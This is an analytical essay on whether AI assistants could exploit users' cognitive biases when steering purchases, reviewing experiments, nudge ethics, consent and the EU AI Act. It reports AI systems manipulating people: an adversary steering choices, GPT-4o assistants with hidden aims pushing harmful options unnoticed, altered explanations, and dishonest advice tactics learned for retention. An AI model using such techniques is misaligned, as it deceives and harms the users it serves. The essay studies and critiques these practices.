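An early experiment showed that a machine could learn to exploit the way people choose. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), people played a simple game of 100 turns. On each turn they picked the left or the right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Each square had to carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 turns, but players collected a reward only if they picked that square on that turn. An AI system, the adversary, decided which turns those would be. Its aim was to make players favour one square, the target. The researchers built it in three steps:

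1. They took the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary and fitted a neural network to them. The network kept a running summary of each player's choices and rewards, and used it to predict the next choice.
2. They froze this network and used it as a stand-in for a human player. The adversary practised against it, earning a reward of its own whenever the simulated player picked the target. Training needed far more games than real people could have played.
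3. They let the adversary play against 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it to decide where the next rewards would go.

The new players chose the target 70 percent of the time. Both squares gave equal rewards, so one would have expected an even split.

Simulated games show how the adversary steered players. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that one. Some players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary put the other square's reward on the next turn, when they wouldn't see it. Schmauder and colleagues add that the adversary could exploit the primacy effect, the tendency of first impressions to stick, but only in players who showed it, and that it treated players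 who kept exploring differently.

An assistant could do something similar with two shops that offer equally good discounts equally often. It would mention the first shop's discounts when the user was about to buy something, and the second shop's just after the purchase. Every statement would be true, but the user would come to think of the first shop as cheap.

Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test a fixed schedule of rewards in this game, so we don't know how much of the 70 percent came from adapting to each person. They did test a fixed schedule in another game, where people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, using no information about the individual player. People still made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, so exploiting human weaknesses doesn't always require a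 personal model.

A model of the wrong kind of chooser is much less useful, however. The researchers trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, which it steered to the target 73 percent of the time. It steered the simulated human players there only 58 percent of the time, and the adversary trained on human data steered the algorithm there only 55 percent of the time. This is the best evidence in the experiment that matching the model to the chooser matters, though humans and an algorithm presumably differ more than two people do.

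The method can also make outcomes fairer. In a third game, people played an investor and the AI system played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee decided how much to send back. One version of the system tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut its repayments, and sent back nothing in the last round. Another version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If someone sent 10 units, for example, it would return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving both with about 20. This version produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did. It also began by building trust, so a player in the early rounds might have struggled to tell the two versions apart.

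None of this shows that the players couldn't resist. They had no reason to prefer either square, so those who went along with the adversary weren't acting against their own wishes. A better test would have paid some of them an extra cent each time they chose the square the adversary was steering them away from. The adversary also controlled the rewards, whereas an assistant that recommends a refrigerator doesn't control how well the refrigerator works.

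### Predicting who is biased

A language model that talks with people about purchases has much less control than that adversary, but it may have more information. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested what such a model can predict. In the study, 1,648 people chatted with a bot about a topic such as their taste in music and then made a decision in one of six classic problems. Three of the problems test framing effects, and three test status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place.

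The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's decision. GPT-4.1 reproduced the human patterns best overall. The table shows the share of decisions it predicted correctly when given only the problem, when also given details such as the person's age and education, and when given the earlier conversation as well.

| Decision | Problem only | With personal details | With the conversation too |
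|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky plans, framed as gains or losses | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurants, with distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or car, with or without an environmental message | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Dividing a budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Choosing an investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Keeping or changing a college job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so the results range from useless to fairly good. The conversation clearly helped with two of the six problems, transport and investment, but accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced everything the participants had said with random text. The model had apparently used the structure of the conversation, which the researchers had designed, and very little of what the participants said, so the improvement is weak evidence that it was modeling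 their biases.

Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so a correct prediction of someone's choice doesn't show that the person was biased. To know whether a frame changed a particular person's choice, an assistant would need to know what they would have chosen under the other frame.

These models are also old, and a few questions about pop music are poor evidence of how somebody handles money. An assistant with a year of purchases to study might do much better. But neither the assistant nor the people who worry about it can assume that a long chat history amounts to knowledge of the user's biases.

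Some participants in the experiment had a simple chat before the decision, while others had to keep track of several musicians, each described by comparison with the one before. The harder conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects but didn't change status quo bias. For the risky plans, the effect sizes imply that if half of people chose a plan under one description, about 60 percent would choose it under the other after the simple chat, and about 83 percent after the harder one. The effect after the simple chat could easily be chance. So an assistant that described five refrigerators by comparing each with the last could make all its users easier to steer by framing, even without modeling their biases.

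*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict how far people's beliefs would move. 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each transcript and predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46.

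The models' predictions were better than chance, but not by much in practice. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. People's ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, so always predicting no change would give an average error of 15.7 points, compared with 14.3 for the best model. The models also made their predictions after reading the entire conversation, whereas an assistant choosing its next sentence would have to predict its effect in advance.

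Shen and colleagues also gave the models each person's demographic details, personality scores and moral values. This helped one of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, but barely changed the correlations of the other three. What people said in the conversation was apparently more informative than their profiles. This suggests that questionnaires may be less useful for steering people than a company might hope, although none of the profiles included an estimate of how a person discounts the future or responds to defaults.

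### Tailored persuasion

Researchers have tested the effect of tailoring most thoroughly in persuasion. The best-known result in its favour is from a 2025 study of online debates by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew basic facts about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of persuasion and attributes it to personalisation. If the odds were initially even, that would raise the chance of persuading someone from 50 to about 64 percent. But comparing GPT-4 with humans doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the opponent from any other advantage GPT-4 has. A fair test of tailoring would compare GPT-4 with and without information about the opponent.

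In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared personalised and non-personalised persuasion by language models. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the models tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. In the simplest form of personalisation, the researchers told the model how strongly the person agreed with a statement and what reasons the person had given. In others, they trained models on people's views together with facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

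Other changes mattered more than personalisation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and a model told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of personalisation was roughly equal to that of one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

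This resembles the last row of the table of invented nudges, where one general method works on nearly everybody. If most people respond to being given many relevant facts, an assistant gains little by working out who prefers stories.

Other results are mixed. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more effective than generic ones, including at raising how much people would pay for a product. Willingness to pay is much closer to shopping than a political opinion is. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a charity that misjudges its donors would do better with generic appeals.

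Tailoring might also work slowly, by making people trust an assistant that seems to know them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. The model had access to earlier conversations for some participants, a summary of a long questionnaire for others, and neither for a control group. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves. That could matter later, because an assistant would use what people share to model their biases. Five days is also short compared with the months that many people have already spent with one assistant.

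Both *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggest that results conflict partly because researchers mean different things by personalisation. It can mean knowing that someone is 43 and votes Labour, knowing their personality, or knowing why they hold the opinion in question. This explanation is probably right, and it means that "tailoring adds little" is too broad a conclusion to draw from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, even though it is by far the largest of these.

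### Changing minds and exploiting biases

A political argument has to give people something they will accept as a reason, and facts about the issue are reasons for nearly everyone. Exploiting a bias doesn't require giving a reason. A default works on someone who never thinks about it, and a loan with nothing to pay today can appeal to a present-biased user who has heard no argument for it. The small gains from personalised political persuasion are therefore weak evidence about what an assistant could do with an estimate of β, the user's present bias. They still give some reason to doubt that such tailoring would be powerful, since many people expected the same of political microtargeting.

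The refrigerator loan shows why biases could be different. A lender that knows which users are present-biased can tailor the offer itself by charging them more, and they will accept even if the message is plain and doesn't try to persuade them.

The user could easily have refused that loan, and nothing about the offer pressed them, but it would be strange to defend the loan on that ground. Whether an influence is easy to resist depends on how easily people can refuse when they don't want what it favours, and this user does want the loan when they sign. They might not wish to refuse until the fourth year of payments. When steering works by changing what someone wants at the time, "easy to resist" is a very low standard unless it also counts what the person wanted beforehand and will want later.

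This helps explain why the evidence seems so inconclusive. Dezfouli and colleagues exploited how people learn from rewards, but in a game where nobody cared which square they chose. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with people who already had views, but gave their models no information about biases. Pilli and Nallur studied biases in conversation but didn't steer anyone. Sahand Sabour and colleagues found that assistants with hidden objectives could shift people towards harmful options, but this doesn't show whether a bias model makes the shift larger.

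### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question needs people who are about to spend real money and who have already said what they want. An assistant would first estimate each person's biases from past purchases and conversations. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups:

- an assistant that gives the facts in a random order and doesn't steer;
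- an assistant that uses whichever single nudge works best on average;
- an assistant that uses the nudge its bias model picks for this person;
- an assistant that uses a nudge its bias model picked for somebody else.

The last group is the important one because it would receive the same mixture of nudges as the tailored group, but assigned at random. Any difference between the two would have to come from matching nudges to people. Comparing the tailored group only with the unsteered group would show that the assistant can influence people, which nobody doubts.

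The researchers should separately count the people who said beforehand that they didn't want the option the assistant favoured, and ask them again some months later whether they want it. If matching works only on people who wanted the option anyway, tailoring makes nudges more effective and leaves them easy to resist, much as Sunstein would hope. If it also works on people who didn't want the option and still don't months later, the usual defence of nudging doesn't cover assistants that tailor.

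The size of the experiment would depend on how much difference matching makes. If matching raised the share of people moved from 10 to 30 percent, as in the invented example, about 60 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If it added only 1.4 percentage points, as the average government nudge does, each group would need about 12,000. Companies that run popular assistants have that many users making purchases every day, and they have the purchase histories. Outside researchers would need a company's help, or would need to build a shop and persuade people to use it for months.

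Such a study would also have to exploit people to find out whether they can be exploited. The researchers could limit the harm by using cheap products, refunding anyone who regretted a purchase and explaining the study afterwards. They could also have the assistant steer half the people towards the option they had said they wanted. That would test whether the same bias model works as well for helping people keep to their plans as for getting them to abandon them.

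## Do disclosure and consent make steering acceptable?

A researcher who exploits people's biases in an experiment has to tell them about it afterwards. Thaler and Sunstein ask for something similar from anyone who nudges. Their publicity test, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, is that a government shouldn't choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public to its citizens.

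The test works well for the instalment plan, because no lender would want to announce that it charges most people $39 a year but charges $59 to those who undervalue later payments. It is less useful for silent ordering. A developer could willingly announce that its assistant lists efficient appliances first for users who balk at upfront costs, and most people might approve. But a user looking at a list of refrigerators still wouldn't know whether the assistant had reordered it for them.

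### Announcing a nudge and being able to spot it

Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government has "type" transparency if it announces which sorts of nudge it uses. Bovens thinks this is too little, because announcing a campaign of subliminal messages wouldn't make the messages acceptable. A government has "token" transparency if it gives notice of every nudge. That is too much to require, since nobody expects a reminder of each law whenever it applies. Bovens settles on a test between the two, which Schmidt borrowed, that a watchful person must be able to tell what a particular nudge is for.

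Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, ask how watchful people would have to be. If an untrained person must be able to spot every nudge, most subtle nudges fail the test. If everyone must become an expert, nudges no longer save people attention, which is one of their main benefits. If a few whistleblowers do the watching, everyone else depends on them. Ivanković and Engelen therefore want people to be free to stay inattentive most of the time but able to notice when a nudge pulls them away from something they care about. This would require some basic education about biases, a public register of the government's nudges, public debate about their aims, and enough experts to alert the public.

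People can also learn to spot nudges from experience. A driver who brakes for a fake pothole painted on the road realises it is fake only afterwards, but may recognise the next one. Someone who buys a refrigerator every ten years gets much less practice. Framing, the technique assistants can use most easily, is among the hardest to spot. Ivanković and Engelen cite research in which framing still influenced people who thought carefully. They don't defend nudges that people can't resist even when told about them.

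### Do nudges still work when people know about them?

Bovens suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, nudgers would have to choose between being honest and being effective.

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were highly educated volunteers with an average age of about 50. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. Each person was randomly assigned a form with choices already ticked, either to prolong life or to minimise discomfort. Some learned about the defaults before they completed the form and others afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such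 as dialysis.

| | Form favoured comfort | Form favoured longer life | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Blank second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still worked after a warning, but its effect was about two-fifths smaller. Roughly 80 percent of participants had said their general goal was comfort, not a longer life. The warning raised choices of comfort by 11 points among people whose form favoured longer life, and by only 4 among the others. So it seems to have helped most where the default went against what people wanted, which is encouraging.

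In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues gave 498 students €10 each and asked how much of it they would donate to climate protection. Some students saw a button suggesting €8. Some of these also read that the suggestion might influence them, that it was meant to raise donations, or both. The suggestion raised donations, and none of the notices made a significant difference. But the experiment was designed to detect a drop of about €1.15 between students who saw the suggestion alone and those who also read that it might influence them. The average donation was only €2.78, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a notice that cut donations by a quarter.

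Bruns, Fillon and colleagues found a similar result in *‘Fear of the Light’?*, which combined 114 comparisons from 19 publications, with 20,988 participants. Disclosure changed the effect of nudges by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Of these comparisons, 103 concerned defaults, and only two came from outside a laboratory or an online study. The results also varied widely, so some notices may have weakened nudges while others strengthened them.

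Disclosing a default can weaken or strengthen its effect. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reports an experiment in which a notice about a default cut the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 percent. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that announcing online defaults in advance made people more likely to go along with them. Michaelsen doubts that such increases would carry over to ordinary life. In many of these studies, the researchers set the default and benefited from it, for instance because it signed people up to answer extra questions without pay. Online participants depend on researchers to approve their work, so they may read a notice about a default as an instruction.

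Many people also don't take in the information in a notice. Michaelsen found several studies in which about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and almost 60 percent noticed it when a notice pointed it out. If noticing a default halved its effect on a person, the notice would reduce an average effect of 20 percentage points to about 17, and researchers would need roughly 4,000 people per group to detect the difference. The experiments therefore show that disclosing a default seldom eliminates its effect, but they can't show that knowing about a default makes no difference.

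A nudge that still works after disclosure isn't necessarily a good one. Ivanković and Engelen point out that disclosure that weakens a nudge has probably freed people from steering they didn't want. When disclosure changes nothing, either people agree with the nudge or they can't resist it. Michaelsen describes an experiment with imaginary apartments in which a notice led people to choose fewer luxury extras but not fewer environmentally friendly ones, which suggests that they used the information to escape only the default they didn't want. The important test of an assistant's disclosure is whether it helps users who really want the cheap refrigerator to choose it, even if total sales of the efficient one barely change.

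### A different list for every user

A public register of nudges suits a cafeteria. It could record that school canteens will put salad at eye level from September, and any parent could go and check. The equivalent entry for an assistant might be that it orders and describes products based on what it has learned about each user. That would cover almost anything, and people couldn't check it together because each user would see a different list.

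Calboli, in *Personalized transparency in digital nudging*, uses the example of a canteen to show how little a general notice can achieve. Visitors read that the manager has arranged things to make them choose healthy food. They know there is a nudge but may not realise that it is the position of the salad, so they can't judge whether it is fair or even likely to work.

Calboli suggests personalising the disclosure as well as the nudge. A user who rarely stops to think might get a more prominent warning than one who always does. Calboli would judge a warning by whether it enables people to deliberate, whatever they then choose. A developer that earns money from sales would be tempted to judge it by its effect on sales. If the developer tried ten notices and kept the one that lost the fewest sales, the notice would become part of the steering. This worry is realistic because Michaelsen describes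 an experiment in which the notice moved people slightly more than the default it disclosed.

On the other hand, an assistant can easily disclose a nudge as it happens, which Bovens thought was too much to ask of governments. It can write above the list, "I've put this one first because you told me in January that you wanted lower bills." A tester could also give the public shared evidence to debate by setting up two accounts that differ in a single sentence, such as "I can't face another big bill this month", asking for refrigerator recommendations many times from each, and publishing the differences between the lists.

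### Steering that nobody can explain

Honestly disclosing how a nudge works requires somebody to understand it. Schmauder and colleagues warn that an AI system may learn to exploit a bias that psychologists haven't discovered yet. Even a well-known bias can have effects a developer doesn't expect. Schmauder and colleagues describe a game in which advisers compete for a client who bets on football. Two honest advisers with the same information give the same advice, so a newcomer can attract the client only by disagreeing. If the newcomer backs the underdog and the underdog wins, the client may switch, because people judge advice by its outcome. Dishonest advisers consistently beat honest ones in experiments of this sort, and algorithms also learned dishonest tactics in tests with simulated clients. A developer who rewards an assistant for keeping its users could unintentionally train it to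 use such tactics, while sincerely telling the public that it learns to give advice people value.

In a milder example, an assistant might learn that showing monthly prices leads more users to buy efficient refrigerators. The developer could truthfully disclose that the assistant does this without knowing whether monthly prices help users plan or just make the cost sound too small to think about.

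The assistant could explain its recommendations, but explanations can steer people too. Li and Yin showed this in 2024, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with systems much simpler than today's assistants. People did one of four tasks, such as guessing from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. An AI system gave them a recommendation and scores for how much each fact had supposedly counted. Li and Yin trained a model of how people responded to these scores, then used it to alter the scores and push people towards chosen answers, without changing the recommendations.

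In three of the four tasks, the altered explanations significantly increased unfairness between groups, such as men and women, on one of two measures. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people, it made their decisions more accurate in three tasks. Either way, participants found the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the originals. So a user who reads a sensible reason above a list of refrigerators can't tell from how it sounds whether it is the real reason. To find out, someone would have to change the supposed reason and see whether the list changed too.

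### Do users notice?

Watchfulness works only if people sense that something is steering them the wrong way. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that they often don't. The 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, one harmful option had a low initial price and fees that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget, much like the instalment plan. Participants rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three GPT-4o assistants, and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, another secretly aimed to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had a similar aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

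According to the results section, people switched to a harmful shopping option in 61.4 percent of cases with the secretly motivated assistant and 28.3 percent with the helpful one. The abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent for the same groups, with no explanation for the difference. For emotional problems, both sections give 42.3 and 12.8 percent. The list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates.

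Yet 86.8 percent of shoppers found the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the honest one. Only 13.2 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, versus 28.9 percent for the assistant that used established manipulation tactics. The tactics apparently made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective.

These figures probably understate how watchful people can be. Nobody asked participants directly whether the assistant had a motive of its own, so some may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The products were also imaginary and unbranded, so few participants can have cared strongly about them, and Ivanković and Engelen expect people to become alert mainly when a nudge conflicts with a settled preference. A buyer spending $300 of their own money might be more suspicious. Still, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has been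 honest.

### What a user can agree to

Users learn from disclosure that the assistant is steering them. If they consent, the assistant would have permission to steer them only in the ways they agreed to.

The weakest form of consent is a click on general terms that allow the assistant to "personalise suggestions". Paunov and colleagues complain that websites already overwhelm people with convoluted legal information about defaults and tracking. But even a user who read every word would learn only what type of steering to expect. The same clause would cover listing an efficient refrigerator first and selling the user an overpriced loan, so consenting to it hardly justifies either.

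Consent to a named goal is better, because the user and the assistant then share a standard. If the user asks for help cutting their electricity bill, the assistant can put the efficient model first and explain why. But the $59-a-year loan also serves this goal, even though the lender takes nearly all of the saving, so the user would also have to set limits on cost.

Users could also write the steering rule themselves, a form of self-nudging. In January, a user might tell the assistant to sort appliances by their total cost over ten years, hide instalment offers, and remind them once of this plan if they hesitate. When they shop in June, the list displays the January rule with a button to switch it off.

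| What the user agreed to | Efficient model first | Loan at $59 a year | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms | Permitted | Permitted | Nothing about this particular list |
| "Help me cut my electricity bill" | Permitted | Permitted, unless the user also limited the cost | Whether the bill goes down |
| The January rule | Required, with a label | Forbidden | The rule and each use of it |

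Ivanković and Engelen compare public nudges to arrangements like the January rule. They argue that because people may commit themselves in advance to a plan, a society should be able to do the same through nudges that anyone can opt out of. They admit that the comparison passes quickly over the problems of monitoring, accountability and sinister ends that collective commitments bring. An assistant raises some of these problems even for a single person, because a company carries out the user's plan and may earn more by doing it badly. So the user needs a record of what the assistant did under the rule, as well as the rule itself.

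### When the user wants out

A self-nudge leaves the user free to ignore it. A commitment device goes further by making it costly or slow to abandon a plan. Suppose the user orders the efficient refrigerator in January, for delivery and payment in June, and agrees to a cancellation fee. When payment is due, someone with a β of 0.6 feels they are giving up $300 for savings worth $274. A $30 fee is enough to stop them from cancelling, because cancelling would otherwise feel like a gain of only $26.

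A user with a stronger present bias needs a larger fee to go through with the purchase. With a β of 0.5, the savings feel like $229, so the fee must be more than $71. But any fee large enough to keep this user from backing out also stops a user who has no present bias but is so short of money in June that every dollar is worth two to them. For this second user, buying costs the equivalent of $600 and brings savings worth $457, a loss of $143. Paying a $72 fee to back out would cost them the equivalent of $144, so they go through with a purchase that hurts them to avoid a slightly larger loss.

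A notice period works better. If the last day to cancel is a week before payment, both the price and the savings are still in the future, so present bias doesn't lead anyone to cancel. Someone who expects to be short of money the following week can still cancel free of charge. The arrangement would need an exception for emergencies in the final week.

If the user tells the assistant in June to forget the January rule, the assistant should follow the June instruction for an ordinary purchase, because the user remembers the plan and also knows what has happened since. The assistant can remind the user of the plan once, because they asked it to, and then do as they say. There is a stronger case for holding a gambler to a request to block betting sites for a month, because one evening of betting could be ruinous and waiting does very little harm.

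The assistant may have partly shaped the consent users gave in January. Loewenstein and colleagues' participants knew about the default when they filled in the blank second form, and it still affected their answers by 11 points. If an assistant offers its users a list of sensible rules with the boxes already ticked, the January decisions it appeals to in June may partly reflect its own suggestions.

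### Telling someone they are present-biased

An assistant could instead tell the user, "You are present-biased." This would inform the user only if it were true, and they may just be short of cash. It also presents a disputed standard as fact. Many people would find it insulting from a shopping assistant, particularly when they were struggling to pay the rent. The statement also steers the user, since the easiest way to prove the diagnosis wrong is to buy the efficient refrigerator.

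The assistant can avoid the diagnosis by reminding the user of the January plan and asking which judgement they want to follow. The question may still influence the user, but they can check that they made the plan, and can reply that the car broke down.

### How to tell whether consent is informed

A click shows very little about consent, and developers could test it much more thoroughly. They could start by asking users to predict what the assistant will do. Someone who understands the January rule should be able to tell which of two unfamiliar boilers it would put first. Multiple-choice questions about the wording are easier to pass by luck. If a question has four options and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, half of users will get it right when only a third know it.

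Developers could also test consent by asking for it in different ways. If 80 percent of users agree when the box is already ticked and 50 percent agree when it is empty, then at least 30 in every 100 agree only because the box is ticked. Consent is more likely to be the user's own if it stays about the same however the developer asks.

The most revealing test would be for the developer to show users, after three months, every occasion on which the assistant had steered them, including what it put first and what it left out, and ask whether this was what they had agreed to. The answers may be unfavorable, since Michaelsen reports that people sometimes think worse of whoever set a default when they learn about it only afterwards. The developer could then ask a random sample of users to switch the steering off and count how many manage it within a minute.

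## What law and developers' rules allow

The European Union has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. Whether the ban applies depends mainly on how badly people are hurt, so it permits much hidden steering that Hausman and Welch would condemn. Some developers set stricter rules for their own assistants, and one forbids exploiting a user's biases even for the user's own good.

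### What the AI Act bans

The ban is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Under point (a) of its first paragraph, nobody may sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have.
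4. The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each condition with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice.

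An assistant with a bias model could easily meet the first condition. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. One of its examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. A technique can qualify even if people are aware of its influence, as long as they can't control or resist it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added.

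The Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring intention, though the word seems to imply it. A system can break the rule if it learned to manipulate people from its training data, or because doing so earned it better ratings, even though nobody wanted that. This is close to Klenk's definition, which relies on function instead of intention. However, a provider doesn't break the rule if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

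The second and third conditions are harder to meet. The Commission says an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Taken literally, this means nobody is fully informed when they read a list of refrigerators that an assistant has ordered without telling them. But the ability to make an informed decision has to be substantially impaired, and it is impaired fairly little when a user can see both refrigerators' prices and running costs.

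Authorities would normally ask how a technique affects the average person in the group it targets. EU consumer law uses a similar standard, an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. An average-person test suits a misleading poster better than an assistant that looks for the people a particular message works on. For this reason, the Commission says authorities may consider a specific individual when manipulation is very tailored. It also cites a 2024 judgment, Compass Banca, in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. An authority would still need evidence that the technique was likely to change behaviour, and the evidence on tailoring is limited.

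### How much harm is significant

Most commercial steering would probably fall outside the ban because it would not meet the fourth condition, significant harm. Financial loss can count, but the Commission wants authorities to consider factors such as how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

The lender charges the present-biased user $59 a year. If the legal baseline is the cheap refrigerator, the loan leaves the user about $8 better off, so there is no harm. If the baseline is paying cash, the harm is about $150 spread over ten years, which few people would call significant.

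The ban might not cover small losses per person, even when they add up to a very large sum. If the lender sells 100,000 of these loans, its customers lose about $15 million in total. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it adds that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

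### Which weaknesses count

Point (b) of the same paragraph bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but nobody has to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

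Point (b) doesn't list present bias, so it doesn't protect a healthy 40-year-old with a good salary and a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.6, however precisely a lender exploits that bias. It doesn't list loneliness either, because anyone can be lonely. Temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may be covered. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

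So point (b) may protect a user who is deep in debt but not one who is merely present-biased, and an assistant can't tell from a refusal which kind of user it is dealing with. A lender that targets everyone who balks at large bills will reach both. If the lender did this inadvertently, the Commission wouldn't automatically treat it as exploiting the poor. It would judge a company differently if the company knew that its system was unlawfully discriminating against poorer people and that serious harm was likely, and did nothing. A lender that had never checked whom its bias model selected might claim it didn't know, but the Commission also asks what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen.

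### The chatbot that helps people stop smoking

One of the Commission's examples is about as close as the law comes to addressing the dispute over well-meant nudges. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from habits such as smoking. The Commission concludes that significant harm is unlikely and the ban doesn't apply, because the health benefits outweigh any temporary discomfort from giving up. It adds that the chatbot makes "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits".

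The hidden message about smoking is much like Hausman and Welch's television message about brushing teeth, but the Commission reaches the opposite result. If the ban doesn't cover that message, it surely doesn't cover silently putting the efficient refrigerator first. The assistant might be wrong about the user, who may need the $300 this month, but even that mistake would rarely do significant harm.

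Elsewhere the Commission gives consent more weight. It says a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and its users freely agree, and that subliminal techniques in psychological treatment require the patient's explicit consent. The smoking example doesn't mention consent. A lawyer could reconcile these cases, since consent helps to show that a technique isn't manipulative, while the smoking chatbot is allowed because it does little harm. But then a developer who is confident of doing good has less legal reason to ask for consent.

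The Commission's account of lawful persuasion is closer to what philosophers have asked for. In that account, persuasion is open, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate it, and may appeal to their emotions. Manipulation is usually covert, often exploits biases and tends to benefit the manipulator. A system manipulates shoppers, for example, if it secretly infers their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Secretly estimating a user's β to decide what to charge for a loan looks very similar, so the $59 loan is probably manipulation by the Commission's description, although Article 5 probably allows it.

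### Where consumer law goes further

The AI Act leaves other laws in force, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they otherwise wouldn't. The Commission notes that, according to the Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. An offer of "Nothing today and $55 a year" that omits the $550 total might well be misleading by that standard. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from using dark patterns.

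A lender could probably comply with the directive by printing the total in large type. That would protect the average consumer, but the present-biased user would still sign, because consumer law is designed to help people who have been misled.

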